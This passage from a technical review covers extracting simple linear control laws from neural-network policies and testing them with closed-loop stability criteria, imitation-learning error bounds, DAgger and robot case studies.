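The second condition concerns how a signal changes in one trip round the loop. If K′ produces a different action from K, the system under K's control multiplies the difference by P/(1 + KP), which gives the change in the reading. Multiplying that change by K′ − K gives a further difference in action. If each trip round the loop shrinks the signal at every frequency, the differences die out.

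For the mass, P = 1/s², where s is the frequency variable of the Laplace transform. The network is K = k + ds and the position-only law is K′ = k, which gives

(K′ − K)P/(1 + KP) = −ds/(s² + ds + k)

At frequency ω, the size of this expression is

dω/√((k − ω²)² + d²ω²)

It equals 1 at ω = √k and is smaller everywhere else, so the law narrowly fails the criterion. The law should fail, because without damping, a swing at that frequency neither grows nor fades, and the effects of random pushes accumulate.

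If the law has a damping gain d′ instead of none, the peak is |d′ − d|/d. The criterion therefore accepts any d′ between 0 and 2d. The continuous-time loop is stable for every positive d′, so the lower limit is exact, but the upper limit rejects stable loops. The criterion also allows an error of only about 0.2 in the restoring gain, although any positive restoring gain keeps the loop stable.

| Law, with k = 1 and d = 0.2 for the network | R² | Peak gain | In closed loop |
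|---|---|---|---|
| u = −p − 0.1v | 0.99 | 0.50 | Stable, with twice the network's mean energy |
| u = −p | 0.96 | 1.00 | Mean energy grows without limit |
| u = −1.25p − 0.2v | 0.94 | 1.26 | Stable, with 20% less variance in position |
| u = −p − 0.2v, when the network adds the dither | 0.50 | 0 | Position within 0.26% of its usual spread |

In the table, the two laws with the lowest R² stay closest to the network's motion. A peak below 1 guarantees that a law is stable, but not that it follows the network's motion closely. The law with half the damping has a peak below 1 and still doubles the mean energy.

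*Interpolatory Weighted-H2 Model Reduction* (2012) turns the criterion into a fitting objective by choosing K′ to make (K′ − K)P/(1 + KP) small. *Frequency-weighted H2-Pseudo-optimal Model Order Reduction* (2019), which credits the criterion to a 1985 work by Enns, starts from an International Space Station controller with 260 internal variables. Even when a controller with a single internal variable replaced it, the combined response of controller and system was almost indistinguishable from the original.

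These results apply to linear controllers and systems. A researcher can apply the criterion to a neural network by using the network's Jacobian, but the criterion then covers only small deviations from the chosen operating point. Ren and colleagues also derive a condition that does not require equal numbers of unstable poles, and they bound how much the replacement raises the LQG cost.

### How fast errors can grow with the length of a run

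Researchers in imitation learning study the same problem without assuming a linear system. They study how much worse than its teacher a student can perform over H steps if it makes few errors on the states the teacher visits.

Ross and Bagnell gave the classic answer in 2010. Suppose the student picks a different action from the teacher on a fraction ε of the teacher's states, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. The chance of at least one mismatch during the run is at most H·ε. After a mismatch, the student may be in a state the teacher never visited and earn nothing more, which costs at most H. The expected loss is therefore at most

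H²·ε

With ε = 0.0001, the quadratic bound is 1 out of 100 for a run of 100 steps, but 100 out of 1,000 for a run of 1,000. The growth can actually be quadratic, for example if one wrong action leads to a state with no reward and no way out. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) notes that three states are enough to construct such a case. If the student can recover from mistakes, the DAgger algorithm makes the growth linear by training the student on the teacher's actions in states the student itself visits.

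Foster and colleagues then show that recordings of the teacher alone can also be enough to avoid quadratic growth. Their student maximises the probability it assigns to the teacher's recorded actions, which is known as minimising the log loss. For n recorded runs, a teacher that always takes the same action in the same state, and a total reward of at most R per run, the student's loss is at most

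8R·ln(2|Π|/δ)/n

with probability 1 − δ. Here |Π| is the number of candidate policies the student can choose from, and the teacher must be one of them. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 recorded runs and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 8.5% of R, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

The proof is based on whole runs instead of single steps. Until their first disagreement, student and teacher visit the same states, so the chance that they disagree at some point in a run is the same whichever of them is in control. Minimising the log loss makes this chance fall in proportion to 1/n. Over H steps, that gives a mismatch rate ε of order 1/(nH), so H²·ε becomes H/n. Ross and Bagnell's result therefore still holds, and Foster and colleagues show that the mismatch rate can shrink as runs get longer.

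This works only if the student uses the same policy at every step. With a separate policy for each step, the number of candidates rises so fast with H that the growth is quadratic again when every step earns a reward. The guarantee is also weaker if the teacher chooses its actions at random, and the number of recorded runs needed can then grow with H².

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction with neural-network students. On a simulated walking robot, the student's shortfall, measured on a reward scale that does not depend on H, did not change as the runs got longer. On the Atari game BeamRider, it decreased slightly.

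The assumption that the candidates include the teacher usually fails for an extracted law, because the law is deliberately simpler than the network. For example, if the teacher is −p − 0.2v, a law that depends only on position cannot equal it, however many runs the researcher records.

Both results also count only exact matches, which is a problem when actions are continuous. A law with a damping gain of 0.2001 instead of 0.2 disagrees with the network whenever the mass is moving, so the mismatch rate is practically 1. The bounds still hold, but they are uninformative because they allow the student the maximum possible loss. Simchowitz and colleagues prove this for a simple case, in which a student learns a function with limited slope from n exact samples. Its average error can be as small as 1/n, although it almost never outputs the exact value.

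They therefore measure errors by their size, and find that the worst case is much worse. They construct a family of systems and teachers that look harmless. Everything in it is smooth and deterministic, and the effects of disturbances die out exponentially both with the teacher in control and with no control at all. A student can learn the teacher's actions on recorded states with a small expected error, proportional to a quantity ε that shrinks as n grows. Yet for every method that learns a simple policy from recordings alone, some member of the family makes the expected extra cost at least a constant times

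1.05^H·ε

until it reaches a ceiling set by the smoothness of the student. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. "Simple" here means that the policy is smooth, reads only the current state, and adds at most random noise that does not depend on the state. A linear law on the current state is such a policy.

The proof uses two systems, each with a teacher that stabilises it but destabilises the other. The recordings do not contain enough information to tell the systems apart. A student that always outputs zero would be safe in both systems but would imitate neither teacher. A student that imitates well makes one of the systems unstable, and the student's small errors then grow exponentially.

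Simchowitz and colleagues also tested students on a system built this way. A network trained with squared error drifted further and further from the teacher. More complex students did better, especially those that committed to several actions at a time. In the long run, zero or random actions led to smaller errors than any trained policy, because the system is stable on its own.

The lower bound is consistent with the good result on the walking robot, because it guarantees only that each such method does badly on some system, not on every system with continuous actions. The lower bound also assumes that the student doesn't know how the system responds. A researcher with a simulator can discard every law whose closed loop is unstable, and the earlier bound for stable loops then applies to the rest.

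Varied recordings also help. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary regression avoids the exponential growth if the teacher stabilises the system and the recorded states are sufficiently spread out. Recordings of settled motion, which leave some gains undetermined, are not spread out enough. If the recordings lack this spread and the system may be unstable without control, like a pole balancing on a cart, no method that uses only recordings can rule out exponential growth.

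### Measurements on robots and in games

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared one-step scores with real rollouts on a low-cost robot arm that had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. A person operating the arm was the teacher, and four kinds of large neural network were the students. ACT and Diffusion Policy learned from scratch, while SmolVLA and π0.5 had been pretrained on other data. Cowling trained them on 12 to 200 demonstrations, measured their action errors on 25 other demonstrations, and ran 82 trained versions on the arm, 930 times in total.

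For each kind of network, versions with lower error tended to succeed more often, with rank correlations between −0.23 and −0.88. But training on more demonstrations both lowers error and raises the success rate, and the correlations were no stronger than this effect alone would produce. For ACT, the correlation was −0.88, and the number of demonstrations alone would produce −0.89. Among versions trained on the same demonstrations, error and success had no detectable relation.

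Between networks, the order was reversed, and lower error went with a lower success rate at 200 demonstrations (a rank correlation of +0.90 between error and success rate). Diffusion Policy had the lowest error and succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts across all amounts of data. Part of the reversal comes from the scoring, because Cowling measured each network's error over the number of steps it executes before planning again. Errors grow with the number of steps, and Diffusion Policy executed 24 while ACT executed 100.

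The most common failure was that the arm never moved from its resting position, which happened in 96% of rollouts with Diffusion Policy and 47% with SmolVLA. In the demonstrations, the person waits briefly before moving, so holding still is the correct action in nearly all the frames that show the arm at rest. A network that always holds still in this position makes an error in only a few frames. But when the network controls the arm, holding still leaves the arm in the same position, so the network repeats the error until time runs out.

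Removing the waiting period from the training data raised Diffusion Policy's success from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70, while its one-step scores became slightly worse. The one-step scores before and after are not strictly comparable, because the test frames also changed. Among the SmolVLA rollouts in which the arm started moving, lower one-step error was associated with higher success (a correlation of −0.81). So one-step error was informative for states that the demonstrations contained.

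The study covers one task, one arm and mostly ten rollouts per version, in dimmer light than during the demonstrations. Diffusion Policy started in 16 of 50 rollouts in brighter light, compared with 2 of 50 in the dimmer light, so the dimmer light caused part of the failure.

*ReShap* compares simpler student models extracted from networks trained with three algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO). On the lunar lander, a decision tree agreed with the DQN network on 78.0% of states and achieved 45.6% of its return. A logistic regression agreed on only 73.0% of states but achieved 198.4% of the return. Neither student was faithful, since achieving twice the network's return also means behaving differently. The return percentages are also hard to interpret, because returns on this task can be negative and a ratio depends on where zero is set.

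The study reports much worse results for the students it calls linear regression. On the lunar lander, their returns were −258% of the network's for PPO and −1,471% for DQN. These students fit a single number to the index of the action and round it, an approach the study itself calls ill-posed. The indices 1, 2 and 3 stand for the left, main and right engines, so a prediction midway between left and right fires the main engine. The poor results therefore do not show that linear laws are unsuitable.

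The logistic regression is also linear in the variables, but it computes a separate score for each action and picks the action with the highest score. On the lunar lander, it kept 99.1% of the PPO network's return, while the tree kept 81.8%. In the game Ms. Pac-Man, the tree matched the PPO and DQN networks almost exactly, while the logistic regression kept 74.1% of the PPO network's return and 87.1% of the DQN network's. A one-step score therefore can't replace a rollout when choosing between kinds of law.

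Plain regression on recordings can also work very well. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and Understanding Neural Weights of Humanoid Policies with Diffusion*, trained networks to control a simulated humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. For each of three motions, they recorded 50 of these networks as teachers and trained a student network to imitate each one by minimising squared error, without further interaction with the simulator. They then tested teachers and students in 512 parallel rollouts.

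| Motion | Success, teachers | Success, students | Tracking error, teachers | Tracking error, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 99.94% | 99.79% | 0.160 m/s | 0.161 m/s |
| Dancing | 99.73% | 99.48% | 0.034 m | 0.035 m |
| Spin kick | 99.72% | 99.19% | 0.047 m | 0.048 m |

Recorded data were enough to teach the students even a fast, unstable motion such as a spin kick. The remaining differences are small, although the students failed 2 to 3.5 times as often as their teachers. Success rates and average tracking error also do not show whether each student moved like its own teacher in paired rollouts.

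The conditions favoured accurate copying. Each student had the same architecture and inputs as its teacher and started training from the same initial weights, so an exact copy was possible in principle. The recordings covered complete motions from many parallel simulations. Cheng and colleagues did not test linear students. For walking, a linear law with the same 99 inputs and 29 outputs would have 2,871 gains, and we cannot infer from the network students' success whether it would keep the robot upright.

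## Finding what an inadequate law leaves out

A law's one-step fit and its rollouts can each be good or poor, and each combination allows a different conclusion.

| One-step fit | Rollouts | What one can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The law is sufficient within the tested range and tolerance |
| Good | Poor | The law's errors are small or rare in the recordings, but the loop amplifies them or carries the law to states where they are larger |
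| Poor | Good | The errors hardly affect the outcome, so the law may be a usable controller, but it does not describe the network where the two disagree |
| Poor | Poor | The law misses much of what determines the action |

Acero and Li (2024), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, extracted policies from networks that made a simulated four-legged robot walk, trot, pace and bound. Their symbolic formulas had an R² of 0.66 to 0.73, and the robot completed at most a couple of gait cycles when a formula ran alone. Two kinds of boosted model, which add up many small corrections, had an R² of 0.95 to 0.99 and kept the robot moving for full episodes.

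A rule can fit the network poorly and still perform well in rollouts. In *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees*, Dhebar, Deb and colleagues (2020) extracted a rule for the cart-pole task that disagreed with the network in about 9% of test states but completed every episode. In the mountain-car task, their rules disagreed in about 8% of states, mostly in a region where the network's choices were erratic, and the car reached the goal in 99.8% of episodes. These results don't show that the cart or the car moved as it did under the network.

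A law that fits well but performs poorly in rollouts is the hardest case to diagnose, because the cause doesn't show up in the fit score. The law without damping in the previous section is an example.

### Tests that separate the causes

| Cause | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Missing variable | A flexible model on the same interface does no better than the law, and adding the variable removes the error |
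| Missing memory | The network's action for the same current input changes with what came before |
| Nonlinearity or saturation | A flexible model on the same interface does much better than the law |
| Undetermined gains | Fits to different episodes give different gains but almost the same predictions |
| Rare decisive states | The error is concentrated in one phase of the task, and failures begin there |
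| Distribution shift | The error is much larger in states the law visits than in the recordings |

A good first step is to train a flexible model, such as boosted trees or a small network, using only the variables available to the law, and score it on held-out episodes. Its error estimates the lowest error any law could achieve with those variables. If the model does well, the variables are adequate and the law's formula is too simple. If it does badly, the variables probably lack some necessary information, although the model may also have had too little training data.

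In Acero and Li's study, the boosted models had the same observations as inputs as the formulas did, so the observations were adequate. Acero and Li add that a longer search might have found better formulas. For most joints, the most important input was a previous action, which can raise any model's score when the movement is smooth. But the boosted models kept the robot moving on their own, so they had learned more than to repeat the previous action.

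Residuals, the network's actions minus the law's, often show what the law is missing. The network in the earlier example outputs −2p, limited to between −1 and 1, and the law fitted to it has a gain of −0.77. The residual is about −0.62 at p = 0.5 and +0.53 at p = 2. This change of sign along one variable is typical of saturation. If the law lacked a velocity term instead, the residual would vary with velocity.

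Residuals that are uncorrelated from step to step are probably sampling noise, which no additional variable will remove. Correlated residuals are harder to interpret because they can come from a missing variable, from the policy's memory or from a nonlinear relationship that the law doesn't capture. The state changes slowly, so any error that depends on it will be similar at consecutive steps.

Adding past readings and actions can also mislead. Suppose the network moves the mass to a target g that differs between episodes:

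u(t) = −0.2(p(t) − g) − 0.5v(t)

A law that reads only position and velocity leaves a residual of roughly 0.2g, constant within each episode. If the researcher adds the previous step's readings and action, regression finds

u(t) = u(t−1) − 0.2(p(t) − p(t−1)) − 0.5(v(t) − v(t−1))

This law is exact from the second step of every episode. It needs no target, because the network's previous action already contains it. But if the law runs without the network and the mass starts at rest with a previous action of zero, every term is zero and the mass never moves. Adding the missing variable, g, solves this.

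A researcher can test whether a network uses memory by feeding it the same current reading after different histories and checking whether its action changes. A network without memory can't react to the history, so if adding past values to the law improves it, the improvement has another cause.

A gain that the recordings don't determine can be wrong and still leave almost no residual in them. In the earlier example where the network acts as −2p − 3v, ridge regression on settled motion gave 0.5p − 0.5v. With q = p + v, the network's action is p − 3q and the law's is p − 0.5q. They agree wherever q is zero, as it is in all the settled recordings. At a state with q = 0.1 they differ by 0.25, and the network's action at that one state is enough to determine the gain on q.

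Undetermined gains and distribution shift often occur together. If the network is linear in the variables the law uses, a law with the correct gains matches the network in every state, however far that state is from the recordings. Distribution shift then causes errors only through gains that the recordings did not determine. If the network is nonlinear, even a well-determined fit can fail in regions the recordings did not cover.

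States that are rare but decide whether the task succeeds hardly affect an average score. If they make up 1% of the recordings and the law's errors there are as large as the standard deviation of the actions, R² falls by only 0.01. The researcher should therefore score each phase of the task separately, and define the phases by events, such as first contact with an object, rather than by time alone.

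Another check is to change how much each kind of state counts in the fit. For a simulated lunar lander, Dhebar and colleagues fitted some trees to the original recordings and others to a balanced set with nearly equal numbers of each action. The trees fitted to balanced data agreed with the network less often (on 71.5% of test states, compared with 81.7%) but completed 93% of episodes, compared with 48%. This may be because landing depends on actions the network rarely takes.

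How well a law imitates the network also depends on how well the network tolerates noise. In *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, Green and Sheppard trained pairs of networks to the same target score, then trained students to imitate each network. The student of the network that tolerated noise better usually played more like its teacher. A researcher can test a network's tolerance by adding random errors the size of the law's residuals to its actions. If the network then fails, the law is likely to fail too.

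### DAgger

Distribution shift can only be measured with the network's actions in states the law visits. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, collects these actions and uses them to refit the law. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced it for imitation learning in general. For an extracted law, the steps are:

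1. Record the network in control and fit a first law.
2. Put the law in control and store every state it visits.
3. Compute the network's action in each of those states, without applying it.
4. Add these pairs to all earlier data and refit the law to the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the law with the lowest error on the states it visits itself.

In step 2, the network can still choose some actions, because an early law may reach states that no later law will. Ross and colleagues report that letting the student act alone from the second round on often works best. Acero and Li's robot, however, became unstable unless the network also acted during data collection. They let the network choose every action at first, then every second action, and eventually only every eighth.

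They also used this alternation as a test. When the network took every second action, the symbolic formulas generally matched the other students. But the formulas depended on the network to correct their errors, and their performance collapsed when the network took fewer than one action in six for walking and trotting, or one in four for pacing and bounding.

The guarantee for DAgger compares the law with the best law of the same kind. Let N be the number of rounds, d_i the distribution of states visited in round i, and ℓ the error at a state. Define

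ε_N = min over all allowed laws of (1/N) Σ E[ℓ(s, law)], with s drawn from d_i and the sum running over i from 1 to N

For runs of T steps, if the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to T, at least one of the N laws has an error on its own states of at most

ε_N + O(1/T)

This version assumes unlimited data in each round and an error measure that is bounded and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction. For a linear law, squared error with a ridge penalty has this curvature. In the proof, refitting to all the data brings the average error over the rounds close to that of the best single law in hindsight, and at least one law must do no worse than the average.

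Ross and colleagues also bound the total cost J. If the error measure is at least as large as the rate of mismatched actions, then

J(law) ≤ J(network) + c·T·ε_N + O(1)

Here c is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the network takes over immediately afterwards. If the network recovers quickly, c stays small and the extra cost grows linearly with T. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, c can be as large as T, and the extra cost grows quadratically again.

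### Bad coverage or an inadequate interface

More data cannot reduce ε_N below the error of the best law the interface allows. This makes DAgger useful for diagnosis, as two examples with the mass show.

In the example with undetermined gains, the fitted law is unstable, so any small disturbance drives the system away from the recorded path. The network's actions in the states it then reaches supply the missing information, and refitting gives −2p − 3v. The first fit had the right form and variables and failed only because the recorded data covered the states poorly.

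If the network computes u = −p − 0.2v and the law reads only position, the first fit is u = −p. Under this law the mass swings ever more widely, but position and velocity remain uncorrelated over full swings. Refitting to the network's actions in these states therefore gives u = −p again, with the same R² of 0.96. Further rounds change nothing because the interface omits velocity. When refitting doesn't help, the researcher can train the flexible model on the same enlarged data to find out whether the problem is the interface or the form of the law.

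*Coupled State-Space Modelling, Control, and Policy Distillation for Hybrid Rigid-Pneumatic Manipulators* (Samuel and Verma, 2026) reports a clear case of bad coverage. The teacher was a model predictive controller (MPC), which chooses commands by solving an optimisation problem, and the student was a neural network. They controlled a simulated arm that alternated motorised joints with air-driven bellows. For an arm with two segments, a student trained only on the teacher's recordings had a root-mean-square action error of just 0.09 on held-out states. But it reached only 55.4% of goals and collided with itself in 16% of episodes, although the teacher never collided. The recordings contained no states near a collision. One round of DAgger raised success to 90.3%, and a second raised it to 93.7% and eliminated the collisions.

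The network's actions may be poor in states unlike those in its training data. A law meant to describe the network should still reproduce those actions, but a law meant to perform the task may work better if it is fitted without them.

### A linear-quadratic case where DAgger is not enough

DAgger records the teacher's actions wherever the student goes, but an early student may go to states that tell it little. Zhang, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Progressive Optimal Path Sampling for Closed-Loop Optimal Control Design*, analyse this problem for a linear-quadratic regulator, a linear system with a quadratic cost. The state x changes at the rate u, and the controller minimises

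(1/T)·∫u(t)² dt + x(T)²

The optimal control is linear in x, with a gain that depends on time:

u = −T·x / (T(T − t) + 1)

The teacher is a solver that computes whole optimal paths from given starting points. Its control contains a random error that is constant along each path and has mean m and variance σ² across paths. The student is given the correct gain and learns only an offset for each moment.

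Zhang and colleagues compare three ways of choosing where the paths start, each using M·T paths in total. Plain sampling starts every path at time zero. Their version of DAgger runs the current student for the full duration and computes new paths from states along the way. Progressive sampling runs the student only up to a chosen time, computes new paths from there to the end, retrains the student and repeats with a later time.

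| Sampling | Expected cost above the optimum |
|---|---|
| Plain | (T² + 1)·(m² + σ²/(MT)) |
| DAgger version | At least T²m²/4 + Tσ²/(3M) |
| Progressive | At most 3(m² + σ²/M) |

For T = 30, M = 100, m = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, plain sampling exceeds the optimal cost by 0.093, the DAgger version by at least 0.023, and progressive sampling by at most 0.0006. The optimal cost from x = 1 is only 0.0011. On a path with a solver error, the state drifts away from the optimum, and the recorded control never corrects this. A new path from the drifted state includes the correction.

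The difference in variance between training states and visited states follows the same pattern. It grows with t² for plain sampling and the DAgger version but stays below σ² for progressive sampling.

The cost grows quadratically only if there is a systematic error. If m is zero, the formula for plain sampling and the lower limit for the DAgger version both grow roughly in proportion to T. When a researcher extracts a law, the target is the network's own action, which can be computed without solver error, so the result is no reason to avoid DAgger, though it is a reason to be careful with long rollouts under a poor early law.

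The practical difference was also smaller when neural-network students learned to land a simulated quadcopter. With 500 starting points, progressive sampling led to 1.17 times the optimal cost and DAgger to 1.19 times. With 300, the ratios were 1.34 for progressive sampling and 1.50 for DAgger.

### A robot that could grasp but not deliver

Jia (2026), in *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse*, compressed Octo, a general-purpose robot policy, from 12 network layers to 8, retaining 86% of its parameters. On 600 held-out trajectories, the compressed policy's predictions were 99.6% as accurate as the original's for the gripper and 100.0% as accurate for the direction of movement. Yet when a simulated arm had to put an aubergine in a basket, the compressed policy succeeded in 0 of 72 trials and the original in 40.

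The ratios compare how well each policy predicted recorded demonstrations. Two policies can predict the demonstrations equally well and still choose different actions, so the ratios do not measure the student's agreement with its teacher.

Jia then counted how far each policy got in 24 of the trials:

| Stage reached | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Moved the object | 20 | 18 |
| Grasped it | 20 | 11 |
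| Held it for at least five steps | 19 | 11 |
| Brought it to the target | 15 | 0 |

The student was somewhat worse at grasping, but it held every object it grasped for at least five steps. It then failed to deliver any of them.

Jia compared the two policies' vertical commands from four difficult starting positions, from which the teacher also failed. The student commanded less upward movement than the teacher, by 6.9 millimetres per step in the first third of the run, 2.8 in the middle third and 10.3 in the last. The two policies could be in different positions by then, so these are not differences between actions in the same state. Four episodes are also very few, and Jia uses them only to choose what to test next.

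To test whether a constant downward bias had caused the failure, Jia tried six upward corrections between 2 and 20 millimetres per step. None led to more than one success in 36 trials. Preventing large downward commands after the gripper began to close preserved the grasp, but at most 2 of 36 trials succeeded. The residual had shown where the student's behaviour differed, but correcting that command alone did not fix the failure.

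After another 5,000 training steps on the original data, the student still succeeded in 0 of 24 trials. Adding recorded data from the task's domain brought its average gripper and rotation commands closer to the teacher's, but it again failed every trial.

The repair replaced half of each training batch with successful runs of the teacher in the simulated test environment. After 8,000 further training steps, the student succeeded in 18 of 36 trials with object layouts that were not in those runs, and the teacher succeeded in 17. A copy trained for just as long without the new runs succeeded in 1 of 36. With the new runs, the vertical difference in the last third shrank from 10.3 millimetres to 0.7.

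Eight layers were therefore enough for this task, and the training data were at fault. It is less clear why the new data worked. They came from the test environment, included only successes and contained the teacher's own actions, and Jia did not vary these properties separately. Jia thinks the most likely explanation is that the old data did not cover the states the student reaches. But the new runs show states the teacher reached, so the repair did not require labels for states the student had visited, which DAgger collects. The student had never been trained on the teacher's on-policy data from this environment, which are the starting point for extracting a law.

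### A pneumatic arm that failed on folded postures

The three-segment version of Samuel and Verma's arm needed several diagnoses. An episode succeeded if the arm's tip stayed within 10 millimetres of the goal for 20 consecutive steps.

Samuel and Verma removed the need for one missing variable, the target posture, before training. The MPC received a target angle or length for every joint and bellows, but the student received only the goal position. Several postures can put the tip at the same point, so the same student input could have required different actions. To prevent this, they used a fixed rule to select one posture for each goal and gave that posture to the MPC. The student needed no additional input, because the goal now determined the posture.

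On a restricted set of goals, a wider student network raised success from about 64% to 78.8%, while the mean squared error on held-out data fell only from 0.0602 to 0.0596. Samuel and Verma explain that the pressure commands were nearly on-off, which made the average error a poor guide to control. Most of the remaining failed runs hovered just outside the tolerance. Giving more weight to recorded moments within 10 millimetres of the goal raised success by 8 points, to 86.8%, compared with 90.1% for the teacher.

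They then allowed more goals and chose postures that needed little air pressure. For nearby goals, these postures folded the arm tightly. The teacher now settled 99.7% of goals, but the student levelled off at 81% after five rounds of DAgger. The student reached 97% of the farthest quarter of goals but only 65% of the nearest quarter. It also did poorly on goals behind the base, where the angle of the base joint jumps from +180° to −180°. Replacing joint angles with their sines and cosines removed the jump. This change and a third hidden layer together raised success to 87.8%.

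Next, Samuel and Verma ran the student 1,000 times and compared its actions with the teacher's. The average difference was 0.60 in failed runs and 0.32 in successful ones. They conclude that the student fitted the teacher badly in certain states. If the failures had come from small errors accumulating, the action difference would have stayed small while the position error grew. The comparison does not show why the fit was bad. The student may have had too few examples in these states, or been unable to represent them.

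They therefore ran more DAgger rounds with goals only from the failing half of the range, near the base or requiring a strongly bent arm. Three such rounds raised the success rate by 2.4, 2.6 and 1.4 points, to 94.2%, without any collisions. An earlier round with goals from the full range had lowered the success rate by 3 points. The labels from the three targeted rounds closed about half the gap to the teacher without any change to the network, so at least part of the error came from too few examples.

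A fourth round lowered success slightly, and a round confined to the very nearest goals lowered it by 9 points overall and by 12 among those goals. Success also depended on which trained version was kept. On the data from before the placed rounds, picking the version with the best rollouts instead of the lowest error gave 91.5%.

### Different laws in different regions

If a flexible model does much better than a linear law on the same variables, several linear laws may be enough, each for its own region. In the trees that Green and Sheppard studied, every split tests one variable and every leaf contains a linear function. A leaf splits if its function's error is still too large. Each action has its own tree, which predicts the network's value for that action, and the student picks the action with the highest predicted value. The trees have no memory, so they can fail if the task depends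 on something missing from the current observation.

*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules for continuous actions. Each split tests a weighted sum of variables, so one split can represent a slanted boundary that would take many single-variable splits to approximate. It fits a linear law in each region, drops variables that hardly reduce the error, and merges neighbouring regions when one law fits both well enough. It then runs DAgger, keeping only the new states in which the rules' actions clearly differ from the network's.

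For the mountain car, with position x and velocity v scaled to between 0 and 1, two rules performed as well as the network:

u = 0.8x + 0.4 in one region

u = 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9 in the other

The formula 0.8x + 0.4 is always positive, and 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9 is always negative, so the car always pushes either right or left. The boundary between the regions decides when the car changes direction, and therefore matters more than the exact gains.

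Such laws soon become hard to read. The largest task that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested has 17 state variables and 6 actions, so one full linear law has 108 coefficients, including offsets. A law with ten regions has 1,080, plus up to 162 for the boundaries. Dropping variables reduces these numbers, but dividing the recordings among regions still leaves fewer from which to determine each region's gains.

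Stability is a less obvious problem, because laws that are each stable can be unstable together. Let the mass move in continuous time under

u = −p − 0.2v while it moves away from the target

u = −4p − 0.2v while it moves back

Either law alone brings the mass to rest. Used together, they pull it back harder than they slow it on the way out, so its speed at the target rises by about 59% with every half-swing. Someone who wants to understand the closed loop cannot see this from the gains in each region and has to follow the mass from region to region, which removes much of the advantage of using a linear law.

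### Tuning the law for reward

The researcher can also stop imitating the network and tune the law's coefficients to increase its reward in rollouts. Dhebar and colleagues did this with their lunar-lander tree, whose tests are nonlinear formulas. They kept the top 4 of its 26 rules and used an evolutionary search to maximise average reward over 20 episodes. Tuning raised the share of episodes the four rules completed from 51% to 96%. The network completed 94% but earned slightly more reward.

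This argument is strong for someone who needs a controller, because imitation quickly finds a readable structure and tuning then corrects the errors that matter for the task. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also suggest training their rules further in the environment.

The tuned law is weaker evidence about the network, because the search changed the law's coefficients without regard to the network's actions. In Dhebar and colleagues' experiments with jointed arms, tuned trees evidently did not need to imitate the network closely to succeed. For an arm with ten links, two methods produced trees that agreed with the network on only 56% and 63% of test states. After tuning, the trees completed 96% and 95% of episodes, compared with 86% for the network.

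For an arm with five links, a tuned tree was reduced to one rule that uses two of the ten state variables and always applies full torque in one direction or the other. The rule completed 99% of episodes, compared with 89% for the network, whose actions changed abruptly and erratically. Two variables are therefore enough for the task, though the network may still use the other eight.

Tuning can also make a controller worse if the reward does not match the intended behavior. When Samuel and Verma trained a student further by reinforcement learning, its reward per episode rose from −594 to −51, but its success rate fell to 14–15% because hovering near the goal earned more reward than settling there.

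If the aim is to describe the network, the researcher can tune the law to match the network's rollouts instead of the reward. One would then minimise

Σ ‖x_law(t) − x_network(t)‖² + λ·Σ (u_law − u_network)²

where the first sum compares paired rollouts and the second compares actions in the same states. This keeps the network as the standard, but the gains can still compensate for a missing variable, so the result needs testing from new starts and with new disturbances. If even direct tuning finds no gains that work, that is informative too. For the mass with position alone, the search would fail until the researcher added velocity or something from which the law can compute it.

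## Whether the law describes the network's own computation

A researcher whose law has passed its rollout tests may want to make any of three claims:

- The law reproduces the network's behaviour under the conditions tested. This is behavioural sufficiency.
- The law predicts the network's behaviour under new conditions, such as a heavier mass or a slower sensor.
- The law's variables and gains correspond to steps inside the network. For example, some quantity in the network stands for velocity, and the network multiplies it by −0.5.

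Sufficiency implies neither of the other claims, and a law can predict well in new conditions without describing the network's internal steps.

### Different computations with the same actions

Suppose two networks both receive the position and velocity of the unit mass, and both output u = −0.2p − 0.5v in every recording. One uses the velocity reading, while the other ignores it and adds up its own past actions. Each action changes the velocity of a unit mass by the action's value, so this sum equals the velocity as long as the mass starts at rest and nothing else pushes it. The law fits both networks with an R² of 1, and they behave identically in every rollout under these conditions.

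Identical behaviour in all conditions would not show how a network computes its actions. One network could compute −0.2p − 0.5v as a single sum. Another could first compute a desired velocity, w = −0.4p, and then act on the difference, u = 0.5(w − v). The formulas are algebraically equal, but only the second network computes a desired velocity. Likewise, the finite-window form of LQG control gives the same actions as the standard form, but without keeping a running estimate of the state.

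*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) looked for this ambiguity in networks small enough that every candidate explanation could be listed. It found incompatible explanations that met the usual criteria at every stage of the analysis.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, constructed an extreme case as a control experiment. For each step of a trained agent's path through a maze, they drew a random hidden state and adjusted it until the output layer gave the agent's action. The actions matched exactly, but the correlation between hidden states and paths collapsed after three dimensions, whereas in the trained network it stayed above 0.7 for ten. The random states do not form a working network, because no learned update leads from one to the next, but they show that a list of actions only weakly constrains the hidden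 states behind it.

### Changing the environment without refitting

To test the claim of prediction, the researcher changes the environment, keeps the law's gains fixed and compares new rollouts. The two networks that behaved identically on the unit mass now separate:

| Change | Law, and network that reads velocity | Network that sums its actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Swings shrink by 16% a step | Swings shrink by 16% a step |
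| Mass doubled | Swings shrink by 8% a step | Swings shrink by 23% a step |
| Both readings arrive one step late | Swings shrink by 1% a step | Swings shrink by 6% a step |
| A single push adds 0.1 to the velocity | Mass returns to the target | Mass comes to rest 0.25 from the target |

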